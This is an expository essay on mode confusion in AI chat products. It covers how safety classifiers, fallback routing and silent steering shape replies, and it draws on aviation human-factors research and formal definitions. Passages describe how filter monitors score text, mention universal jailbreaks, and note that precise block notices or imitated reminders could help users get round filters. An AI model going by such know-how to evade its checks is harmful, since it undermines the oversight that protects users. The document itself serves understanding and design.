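# Mode confusion between a language model and its separate safety filters

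## How a language model and its safety filters produce one reply

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes an automated system is in one mode but it is in another. A mode is a state in which the same input leads to different behaviour than it would in another state. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, mostly use the term for aircraft cockpits, but AI products can cause the same confusion. Many of these products surround a language model with safety filters, which are extra components that check requests and replies. A filter may stop a reply, cut it short, pass the request to another model or change how the model works. The user gets one reply in one chat window, usually under one product name. Users have to guess which component was responsible for the reply, and developers often do too.

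Suppose a nursing student asks a study assistant how botulinum toxin stops a muscle from contracting and gets the reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." The language model that writes the assistant's replies (the "generator") may have written this line, either because of its training or because the app's developer told it to avoid the subject. A safety filter may instead have blocked the question and returned a preset message. Or the filter may have returned no text, and the app displayed an apology its developer had written in advance.

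Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, for running other companies' models. AWS's troubleshooting article *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* traces refusals there to several layers, including each model's training and the platform's own abuse detection. The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show which layer produced it. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings > Blocked Input Messaging*, which documents a third-party tool for configuring Bedrock's filters, gives "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question" as a sample message for blocked requests, even though the filter returns it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned developers in an older version of *Streaming refusals* that a block came with no refusal message and that they had to supply one.

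The right next step depends on which component produced the apology. If the app's instructions led the generator to decline, the developer can edit those instructions. If a filter blocked the request, resending it to the same model will usually get it blocked again.

### From request to reply

The study app sends the student's question inside a longer text, called the context, which normally also holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier turns of the conversation.

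Bedrock checks the input next, evaluating it against all the developer's configured policies in parallel, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the check blocks the input, the service returns the developer's preset message and discards any work the generator has done. If the input passes, the generator writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, choosing each one based on the context and the tokens before it.

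Then the service checks the reply. If the reply fails, the service may mask its sensitive parts or replace all of it with the preset message. AWS charges for the generator's work in this case, but not when the input check blocks the prompt. The student may see the same message in both cases, although the generator had written a complete answer before the reply failed the check.

Most chat products stream the reply, showing it while the generator is still writing, so their designers must choose when to check the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk of text until the scan finishes, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately while the scan runs, so the student could read a few sentences before the filter flags them.

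The app controls the last stage, delivery. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to write their own friendly messages for blocked replies, so the last message a user reads can come from a developer who never saw the request.

### What happens when a filter fires

A model refusal is a refusal that the generator itself writes, in the same way it writes any other reply. Training or instructions can cause one. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained this coding model to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems and to "safe-complete" riskier requests that have both good and bad uses, which means giving as much help as it can without the risky part. Through the system prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells the model to decline requests for song lyrics and to keep declining reworded versions for the rest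 of the conversation.

Filters work alongside the model's safety training. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) lists "automated classifier-based monitors" in this role. Filters vary a lot in what they do to the model's work when they intervene.

If a filter blocks a reply before any output, the developer receives an empty reply or a preset message. If it blocks the reply partway through, a fragment remains, perhaps half a sentence. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the fragment as incomplete and discard it. If an app keeps the fragment, its users see what looks like a crash.

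Fallback means passing a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. When a biology filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as less able to help someone with bad intentions. OpenAI likewise routes some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to less capable models. The user still gets an answer, which may be a good one, but it comes from a model they did not request.

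If a Claude filter blocks a streamed reply partway through and the developer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, a second model continues from where the first stopped, and the user reads one continuous answer written by two models. Without streaming, the system discards the first model's partial text and the second model starts again. For some categories of request, Anthropic recommends no fallback model, so the block stands under the default setting. The block also stands if the fallback model is overloaded, so whether the same filter decision leads to an apology or a full answer can depend on when the user sends the request.

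Fallback can also outlast the request that caused it. Under sticky routing, the system sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Anthropic keeps this routing decision for about an hour. If the student moves on from toxins and asks for help with her essay's grammar, the fallback model will probably answer that too, though Anthropic warns that the requested model may return at any time.

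Other interventions let the generator keep working but change its input, for example by inserting text into the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Anthropic also has a set of named reminders and warnings, including "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder", which it may send to the model "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". This blurs the line between a model refusal and a filter's action, because if the generator declines after receiving such a warning, the filter prompted the refusal but the generator wrote it.

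The other method changes the generator while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and processes them with billions of learned numbers, its weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the activations to push the output in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a system can switch on for some requests and leave off for others. Anthropic named both techniques in describing Fable 5's first safeguard against AI-development requests, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The safeguard was meant to be invisible to users, but Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make it visible. A silent modification is a change to the prompt or the generator's workings, made after a filter fires and without telling the user. The student then gets a worse answer, with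 no apology to show that a filter fired, and will most likely conclude that the model is not very good at the subject.

### What reaches the generator

The generator works from its training and its context. It has no access to the filter's log, the app's display or the routing decision. It receives information about outside events only if somebody adds it to the context.

| Event | Author of the words on screen | What the context holds on the next turn |
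|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Generator | The request and the refusal |
| Block before output | Filter's preset message, or the app | Nothing, if the app removes the turn; an apology, if the app saves one |
| Block partway through | Generator up to the cut, then filter or app | Nothing, if the app discards the fragment; otherwise an unexplained fragment |
| Fallback | Fallback model, sometimes after an opening by the generator | A reply whose text need not reveal its author |
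| Text inserted into the prompt | Generator | The reply, and the inserted text only if the system keeps it |
| Change to activations or weights | Generator, with altered workings | The reply alone |

With Claude, the conversation history is expected to contain no record of a block, because Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the blocked turn, or clear the history, before continuing. Otherwise, the blocks will continue. If the student then types "Why did you refuse?", the generator receives a question about an event that does not appear in its context. It may be worse if the app saved its own apology as an assistant turn, because the generator then receives the apology where its own earlier replies appear, with nothing to show that a developer wrote it.

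Inserted text reverses the situation, because it gives the generator information that the user may lack. It is limited as evidence, however, because Anthropic appends at least one of its reminders to the user's own message, where users can type text that imitates a reminder. The system prompt for Fable 5.1 therefore instructs the model to treat such passages with caution. A developer can also add a useful fact to the context with little effort. For example, the same prompt mentions that people can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages claiming to come from a different model may be accurate.

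### How a classifier reaches its verdict

Most safety filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A safety classifier typically scores how likely a text is to be harmful and flags the text when the score passes a threshold set by the developers. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also stops more harmless text, an error called a false positive.

Developers sometimes accept many false positives on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries, and said it preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries sent to a fallback model by about 85% in its tests. A question about how a toxin works might have gone to Opus 5 in July and to Fable 5 in September, though neither model had changed.

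Anthropic's design is the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop people without expertise from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially through "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example requests and replies that follow or break these rules. The researchers then train the classifiers on these examples, together with paraphrases, translations and a pool of harmless material.

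The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the whole input before the generator answers. The other reads only the output. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the text so far, and stops the stream if that probability passes a threshold. The decision to stop a reply partway through therefore depends partly on a prediction of the rest, so a user may find nothing wrong with the fragment on the screen.

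How often the system stopped harmless requests depended on the version. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, because its designers had prioritized robustness. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. With a different constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of roughly 1.74%. These figures are averages over all kinds of users. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so people who often ask such questions should expect more blocks than other users.

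Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed both the inputs and the order of the checks. Their "exchange classifier" reads the reply together with the request, since a passage that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. To save computing costs they put a very cheap check in front. This is a linear probe, a formula that takes the generator's activations at each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results up to a score:

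*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the activations from all the generator's layers, *W* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. They also designed the training so that the probe can rate the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless, which should make its blocks depend less on predicting the rest of the reply than the 2025 blocks did. When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier and combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

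In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in "shadow" on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Because that figure includes correct flags, the system flagged at most 0.05% of traffic by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% of 2025, but the improvement looks smaller in their own table of systems. Their version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The final system is better mainly because it uses less computation and is more robust.

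A safety filter with a low average error rate can still often wrongly flag a developer whose traffic resembles what it looks for. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes (strings of characters that identify versions of code), other encoded data and very complicated system prompts can all set off the weapons filter. OpenAI's figures for its cybersecurity monitor suggest a similar problem. That monitor also has two stages, a fast classifier that picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model that judges it. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the replies that the reasoning model flagged should have been flagged. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical user's experience, but a better one to that of a security professional,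 whose everyday requests are borderline.

### What "separate" means

The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs while the generator writes and takes the generator's activations as its input, so it does not read the text independently, as a separate program on a different machine would. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, with a probe as the first level and a prompted language model, which takes more compute, as the second. Such a probe could be classed as a separate filter or as a part of the generator that checks what the rest is writing.

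A safety filter can be built from the same model as the generator and still be separate from it. Anthropic builds many of its classifiers out of Claude models, and the 2025 prototype came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it guarded. The prototype was still a second copy with its own weights and its own job, and few people would call its verdict a refusal by the generator. Independence of judgement is not a much better test of whether a filter is separate. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe inside the generator agreed less closely with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so by that measure the probe was the more independent component.

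A better test is to ask what would happen if engineers removed the component. Without the probe, the generator would write the same reply to any request on which the probe does not fire, apart from random variation, because information flows only from the generator to the probe. A trained tendency to refuse fails this test because it sits in the same weights that write every other reply, so engineers cannot remove it without changing the generator. A system prompt also fails, because it is in the context for every request. One idea that Cunningham and colleagues suggest for future work is to feed the classifier's signals directly into the model's choice of tokens. That design would fail too, at least if the signals affected replies that the filter had no reason to stop.

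The probe is trained on the activations of a particular model, so a developer who replaces the generator needs a new probe but could in principle keep an external classifier. This dependence affects maintenance and does not change which component acted on a given request.

From here on, a safety filter is a component separate from the generator's trained behaviour that checks requests or replies and can trigger an intervention. It is separate in the sense that removing it would not change the generator's reply to any request where it does not trigger an intervention. When it does trigger one, the intervention counts as the filter's, even if the generator writes every word the user reads.

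## What human-factors research found about mode confusion

Human-factors researchers studied mistakes about modes long before language models had safety filters. They studied text editors first and then airliners, and nearly all their evidence comes from machines like these. Their definitions apply fairly well to AI products, but their remedies apply less well because a chat window differs from a cockpit in several important ways.

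### From text editors to airliners

Early text editors had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands, and people often typed text while the editor was in command mode. In one experimental editor, trying to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, called this a mode error and traced it to a wrong classification of the situation. The person correctly carries out an intention that would be sensible in a different situation. Norman's examples include someone who picked up a ringing office phone and shouted "Come in".

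Norman classed mode errors as slips, meaning actions that the person did not intend. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, found this awkward because the person does intend the action but is wrong about the state of the machine. They describe a mode error as a joint breakdown, in which the user loses track of the mode and the machine treats the same input differently in different modes. The machine's part matters to designers because they can usually change a machine more easily than its users.

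An airliner's autopilot sometimes changes mode without the pilot commanding the change, for instance when it reaches a target altitude, or when the pilot asks for such a steep climb that the aircraft would lose too much speed. These indirect mode changes make a new kind of error possible. A text editor changes mode only when someone presses a key, so its user has to do something before a mode error can occur, but a pilot who misses an indirect change can make an error by doing nothing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods therefore emphasized "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

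An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drawing on a chapter they wrote with Charles Billings, describe how one develops. First a gap opens between what the crew think the automation will do and what it will actually do. Later, perhaps much later, the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started its descent, and the crew notice that something is wrong. In cases like this, the gap is the mode confusion, which the crew discover through the surprise. If the aircraft never does anything odd, the confusion can continue without a surprise.

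### Confusion, ignorance and misplaced trust

People can misuse a machine without being confused about its mode. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who answers a text message while the car steers itself in a mode that still requires the driver to watch the road. The driver may think the car is in a more automated mode that allows texting, which would be mode confusion. But the driver may also know the mode and decide that the message matters more, or trust the car to drive safely. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case.

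Plum and Shi also pass on a distinction between knowing what each of a system's modes does and knowing which mode is active now. Some researchers reserve "mode confusion" for people who know what the modes do but are wrong about which one is active.

Suppose the study assistant passes the nursing student's toxin question to a weaker model. If she has never heard of fallback, she doesn't know how the system works, and a label reading "fallback model" would mean little to her. If she knows about fallback but assumes the usual model answered, she is confused about the mode, and the label would correct her. If she reads the label and still copies the answer into her notes without checking it, the problem is misplaced trust.

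Someone who knows generally how a system works sometimes still can't tell its modes apart. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident from Degani's driving. On a rainy night he set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour, and when the traffic sped up he pressed the accelerator and drove on at about 60. Some ten miles later he took his exit and lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow for the turn. The cruise control took over again just below 40, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

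The car had no display showing that the cruise control was engaged, and its switches looked the same whether the system was just on or was waiting to resume a set speed. Even a driver who fully understood the system could not have told these states apart without remembering the last ten miles of driving. Later researchers formally defined mode confusion in terms of this kind of mismatch between a machine's states and what its user can distinguish.

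### Twenty pilots in a simulator

In a 1994 study, Sarter and Woods tested how well airline pilots understood and kept track of the Boeing 737-300's automation. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular service, and the other six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller while an observer recorded what each pilot did and said. The researchers had already collected pilots' reports of being surprised by the automation, and they built the flight around similar situations.

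Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, moves the throttles to takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. The other four correctly said to disconnect it, though one knew this step only as standard procedure and could not explain its purpose.

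Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main display showed the loss only by dropping some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Some pilots also entered new targets into the automation but forgot to switch on the mode that would follow them. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots.

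Sarter and Woods chose these situations because they expected pilots to have trouble with them, so the figures do not show how often pilots go wrong on ordinary flights. The sample was also small, and the pilots were volunteers. Some of the questions tested general knowledge more than awareness of the current mode. By the researchers' count, thirteen pilots did not understand what the autothrottle does during takeoff. Three others could explain it but did not use what they knew when they needed it. The researchers call this "inert knowledge", and it suggests that giving people more facts may not be enough to cure mode confusion.

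Some pilots were surprised afterwards to learn what they did not know about the automation. Surveying them only on whether they understood it would probably have missed much of the problem.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter, flying from Lyon, hit a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

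A320 pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. They entered both on the same panel, and the active mode determined how the autopilot treated the number. Woods and colleagues point out that the two entries looked almost the same on the display, although "two point five degrees" and "two thousand five hundred feet" are hard to mix up when spoken aloud.

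According to Woods and colleagues, the crew entered 33 while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, which instructed the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. The crew had less than a minute to detect the problem and did not do so. Investigators inferred that the crew probably meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and believed the autopilot was in the mode for angles. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses roughly 900 feet a minute. If the investigators were right, the crew had instructed the aircraft to descend nearly four times as fast as they intended.

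The inference is good, partly because other crews had made the same mistake. After the crash, the head of safety at British Airways wrote that one of the airline's A320s had flown in vertical-speed mode while its pilots thought it was following a set descent angle. A ground-proximity warning alerted them and they broke off the approach. Another airline had recorded two similar incidents. Still, flight recorders don't show what pilots believe, and a slip of the fingers or a fault in the panel could have produced the same instruction. The Air Inter aircraft also had no ground-proximity warning system, so even if its crew did confuse the modes, that would be only part of the explanation.

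### Whether the term explains anything

"Mode confusion" can label an accident without explaining it. An investigator may conclude from a wrong entry that the crew were confused, and then use the confusion to explain the wrong entry. The field's vocabulary makes this easy. Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase, although they use it themselves. Plum and Shi warn that researchers often infer mode confusion from behaviour that could have other causes.

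The term "mode confusion" can also end an inquiry too soon. *Perspectives on Human Error* observes that the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the failure, and an inquiry that concludes the crew lost track of the mode has stopped there too. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts two approaches to such accidents, one that measures an individual's thinking against a norm and one that examines how people and machines together made sense of the situation at the time. The crew in the accident he examines had no suitable training, written guidance or documentation to prepare them for what the automation did, so calling them confused would be true but would not help anyone prevent another accident.

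Woods and colleagues share much of this worry. They treat an error as the starting point of an investigation, and they see mode errors as symptoms of how designers built the machine. They find the term useful because it directs attention to features that anyone can check before an accident, such as whether the same entry means different things in different modes, whether the machine changes mode unasked, and whether the display would make that change obvious. They also warn against correcting only the particular mistake that came to light. Training captains at British Airways had developed their own training against confusing angles with vertical speeds, which may have helped with that mistake but would not help with any other pair of modes that looked alike.

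This defends the term better as a description of machines than of people's minds. The A320's display made two very different instructions look alike, which was a hazard whether or not it misled the Air Inter crew. Any claim about what a particular person believed needs separate evidence. Similarly, a log of an unlabelled fallback can show that an AI product put its user at risk of confusion, but someone has to find out what the user thought had happened to know whether they were confused.

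### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's review of twenty years of research on mode errors in cockpits, lists poor feedback and an inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes. The remedies researchers proposed mostly address these causes, but there is less evidence that they work than that the problem exists.

The most obvious remedy is to have fewer modes. Woods and colleagues mention an "open descent" mode that pilots of one aircraft could enter in at least five ways, three of which did not involve selecting it. An unintended switch into this mode contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. Pilots seem able to do without many modes. According to Woods and Sarter, airlines train pilots on only a "basic" set of modes, but disagree about which ones are basic. This disagreement helps explain why manufacturers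 keep adding modes, since each customer wants different ones. The case for removing some modes is strong, but it rests on how pilots behave with existing systems. A trial in which a simpler autopilot led to fewer errors would be stronger evidence.

Better mode indicators have more direct support. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992), Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton reported two text-editing experiments in which they counted how often people typed text in command mode or gave navigation commands in insert mode. Some participants changed mode with a key and others with a foot pedal, and some in each group also had a visual sign of the current mode. Both the visual sign and the physical feel of the pedal reduced errors, and the pedal worked better. Woods and colleagues caution that systems with only a few modes may be a poor guide to more complex ones.

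In the simulator study, several pilots failed to notice when symbols disappeared, so removing a label is a weak way to tell users that something has changed. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, says that an automated system should keep users informed of its operating mode and tell them when it fails or its performance degrades. The standard is evidence of what experts recommend, but not of how well the recommendation works.

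Practice appears to help pilots with everyday handling of automation, but it may do less for their understanding of it. In the simulator, experienced pilots were much less likely than trainees to forget to switch on a mode. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain events in which working automation did something unexpected, and analysed 178 questionnaires. For the simplest event, in which the aircraft overshot a radio beam after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. For a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits, only 21% did. Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted how well pilots did.

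Mauro and colleagues conclude that airlines rely too much on teaching fixed procedures. They recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target. Their survey supports the need for this training, but they did not test it.

The remaining proposal is to give users better feedback when a mode changes. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discover their misunderstandings from the aircraft's behaviour, after the displays have failed to alert them. Telling pilots to watch the displays more closely does not usually help. Woods and Sarter want displays that draw attention to changes, show what the automation will do next and let a pilot spot trouble at a glance. They cite the moving map as a model because it already does this for an aircraft's horizontal path. They also warn that feedback can come too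 often or at the wrong moment, and that adding an alarm for every past problem gives the crew more signals than they can take in.

A stricter design could require the crew's consent before any mode change. Woods and colleagues doubt this would work well, because automation is supposed to reduce people's work, and frequent approval requests add some of it back.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

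Woods and Sarter write that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They were writing about cockpits, but the same test can apply to a language model with safety filters.

Such a system changes mode without a command, since users do not ask for a fallback. The closest equivalent in a cockpit is a protection that changes the autopilot's mode to keep the pilot from endangering the aircraft. Sticky routing resembles Degani's cruise control, because an earlier action leaves the system in a state that the user may have forgotten or never noticed.

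Chat users often get weaker feedback than pilots do. Pilots can check their mode labels, however crude, against the altimeter and the movement of the aircraft, while a chat user may have only the reply. Language models also give answers of uneven quality, so a poor answer isn't an obvious sign of a change. A crew in the wrong mode will usually see the aircraft do something odd eventually, but a user whose request triggered a silent modification may never notice it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many users are confused.

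The comparison with pilots is weaker when it comes to what users know. The pilots in the simulator had trained on the aircraft and knew that it had modes, even if they misunderstood some of them. Many people who use a chat assistant don't know that it has modes. In the narrow sense that some driving researchers prefer, these people are ignorant rather than confused. Under the broader definition, a user who assumes the requested model wrote the reply, when a different model did, has a false belief about the mode, even without knowing the word "fallback". The broader definition seems more useful here, as long as designers remember that a brief label that might be enough for a pilot may need an explanation the first time a chat user sees it.

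Developers' position is closer to that of pilots, since they can read the documentation and inspect the data returned with each reply. But their knowledge can quickly go out of date, for instance when a company retrains a classifier, as Anthropic did with its biology filter.

A chat product also presents everything as the words of one speaker. Sarter and Woods noticed that pilots tended to think of two control panels as separate systems, although engineers had built both as parts of one. Chat users are likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a generator, a filter, a fallback model and an app as a single assistant. In a classic mode error, the user is wrong about the state of one machine. Chat users may also be wrong about how many components there are, and so may blame the generator for another component's decision. Better mode indicators would not fully solve this unless they also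 identified the component that acted.

The advice to give users more feedback carries a risk in AI products that cockpit researchers did not have to consider. Cockpit designers can normally assume that pilots want to land safely and that clearer information will help them do it. But a user who wants help with a weapon could use a precise notice about which filter was triggered, and at what point, to find a wording that gets through.

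The Air Inter crew also had less than a minute, while the student can reread a reply for as long as she likes and ask a teacher about it. This extra time should make many errors in chat products easier to recover from, at least for users who suspect that something is wrong. For the same reason, aviation accident records are no guide to how much harm mode confusion does in these products. The researchers' methods are more useful here than their figures. For example, a developer could build a test conversation around a fallback or a block and then ask people what they think just happened.

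Finally, unlike an autopilot, the generator can write explanations of its own behaviour. Woods and Sarter list "Why did it do this?" among the questions that pilots ask about their automation, and a pilot who asks it aloud is usually asking another pilot. If the student asks the study assistant the same question, the generator will probably answer. After a filter block that left no trace in the context, that answer will be a guess, and she may well mistake it for a report of what happened.

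## Finding the states that users cannot tell apart

A developer can look for likely mode confusion before release by making a table of the states the system can be in and what the user sees in each, then finding states that look the same but require the user to do different things. This check would have flagged the cruise control Degani describes, whose switches looked the same in two different states.

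The formal basis for the check comes from Bredereke and Lankenau's *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (2004). They surveyed earlier research, found no rigorous definition of "mode" or "mode confusion", and wrote definitions exact enough for software to test. They applied these definitions to a robotic wheelchair that shares the driving with its user.

### A definition that software can check

Bredereke and Lankenau describe a machine only by events that happen outside it, such as a button press or a light coming on. A trace is a sequence of events that the machine can perform. Traces alone are not enough, because people are also surprised when an event they expect does not happen. In one well-known incident, the captain of an MD-88 airliner set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. A change to the vertical speed disarmed that mode without the captain's knowledge, and the aircraft kept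 climbing.

The definition therefore pairs each trace with a set of events that the machine may withhold after it. The set is a "refusal set" and the pair is a "failure", but neither term implies that anything has gone wrong, and a refusal set has nothing to do with a model refusal. One description, P, refines another, S, when P does nothing and withholds nothing that S does not allow:

S ⊑F P if and only if traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

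A mode confusion then occurs if and only if

SENSE_M_SAFE(REQ_M_SAFE) ⋢F SENSE_SAFE(REQ_SAFE)

The symbols have these meanings:

- REQ describes how the machine behaves in its surroundings.
- REQ_M is the user's mental model of that behaviour.
- SENSE translates events in the world into events in the user's mind, and leaves out or distorts whatever the user cannot see or fails to notice.
- SENSE_M is the user's own idea of what they can and cannot perceive.
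- SAFE marks a version reduced to what matters for safety. The analyst reduces REQ, and the user reduces REQ_M.
- ⋢F means "is not refined by".

A mode confusion exists if what the user perceives could ever differ from what the user expects in a way that matters for safety. Without the restriction to safety, the same definition describes an automation surprise. A mode is everything the machine may do or withhold from now on, so two states are the same mode if they can't lead to any difference that matters. In the wheelchair study, Bredereke and Lankenau reduced speed commands between −42 and 84 centimetres a second to three values: standstill, slow and fast.

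They note that analysts can reduce a system using a criterion other than safety. For the study assistant, it makes sense to keep only the differences that affect what the student should do next or how much she should trust the answer.

Because the definition covers every possible sequence of events, it can detect a confusion well before anybody notices it. Bredereke and Lankenau give an example of a machine with four modes and a user whose mental model has only three. If the user enters *a* four times, the machine produces the outputs the user expects, *x*, *y*, *z*, *x*, so a tester who tried only this sequence would find nothing wrong. If the user enters *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the user expects the same outputs, but the machine produces *x*, *y*, *z*, *z*. The user loses track of the mode at the second entry and finds out at the fourth.

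The refinement is also needed in only one direction. Other researchers who used such tools required the machine and the mental model to be equivalent, but Bredereke and Lankenau think this is stricter than necessary. A student who knows that either of two models may answer, and that she can't tell which, expects both outcomes, so neither surprises her. On this view, a general warning that "a different model may sometimes answer" would technically remove the confusion, though it would be a poor remedy.

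The student would have to keep every possibility in mind at each turn. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) warn that the possibilities can multiply if a long time passes without an event that shows which one is correct. They recommend adding an observable event that shows the user which choice the machine made.

Taken literally, the definition misses the case where a silently modified answer looks like a normal one and nothing later reveals the change. The student is wrong about the mode, but what she perceives always matches what she expects, so the definition does not count this as mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau partly cover this case by requiring SENSE_SAFE to be one-to-one, which means the user perceives different events in the world as different. Grouping states by how they look to the user is a simple way to test that requirement.

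### Where the mismatch comes from

Bredereke and Lankenau sort mode confusions into four classes by cause:

1. The user has incorrect knowledge of the system or its surroundings.
2. The user knows the system well but leaves out something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand.
3. The user fails to observe an event, either because it is out of sight or because their attention is elsewhere.
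4. The user has a correct simplified model but makes a mistake in applying it, for example by forgetting which mode is active.

Their 2002 paper, which did not include the class for mistakes in applying a model, gives a way to tell whether a mismatch comes from wrong knowledge or poor observation. The analyst imagines a user with perfect senses. If the mismatch remains, the cause is wrong knowledge; otherwise, it is poor observation. For the study assistant, a developer can imagine that the student sees every event in the system as it happens. If she would still go wrong, an explanation would help her more than another label.

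The wheelchair study found both kinds. The wheelchair brakes or steers around obstacles by itself, and in a tight turn its back end can swing towards something behind the user's head. If the chair stops for that obstacle, the user sees only a more distant one ahead and can't explain the stop. Bredereke and Lankenau found this problem just by writing down what the user can see.

A model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events, found that the user had a false belief about the chair. The user, Lankenau, believed that the wheels always straightened when the chair stood still, but the chair could hold them at an angle. Someone with this belief might not turn the wheels before setting off, and then be unable to turn sharply enough to miss an obstacle. Lankenau had seen the source code and knew the chair well, which is a good reason for developers not to rely on their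 own sense of what is obvious.

### Seven states and three displays

Suppose the study assistant can be in any of seven states after a reply, and its developer is choosing between three displays. The first shows only the text of the reply. The second adds a notice at the moment the system switches to the fallback model. The third shows the text with a full technical record, which lists the model that wrote the reply, any logged filter action and the reason for the routing. The app's preset apology for a block is worded like the generator's own refusals.

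| State | Useful next step | Text only | Text with a notice at the switch | Text with a full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | None | Answer | Answer | Answer; requested model, no filter action |
| Model refusal | Explain the purpose of the question | Apology | Apology | Apology; requested model, no filter action |
| Block before output | Remove the flagged material | Apology | Apology | Apology; filter block before output |
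| Block partway through | Remove the flagged material | Fragment | Fragment | Fragment; filter block during output |
| Fallback answer | Check the answer, or edit the message and retry | Answer | Answer and notice | Answer; fallback model, filter fired on this turn |
| Later turn under sticky routing | Start a new conversation | Answer | Answer | Answer; fallback model, routed because of an earlier turn |
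| Silently modified answer | Check the answer against another source | Answer | Answer | Answer; requested model, no filter action |

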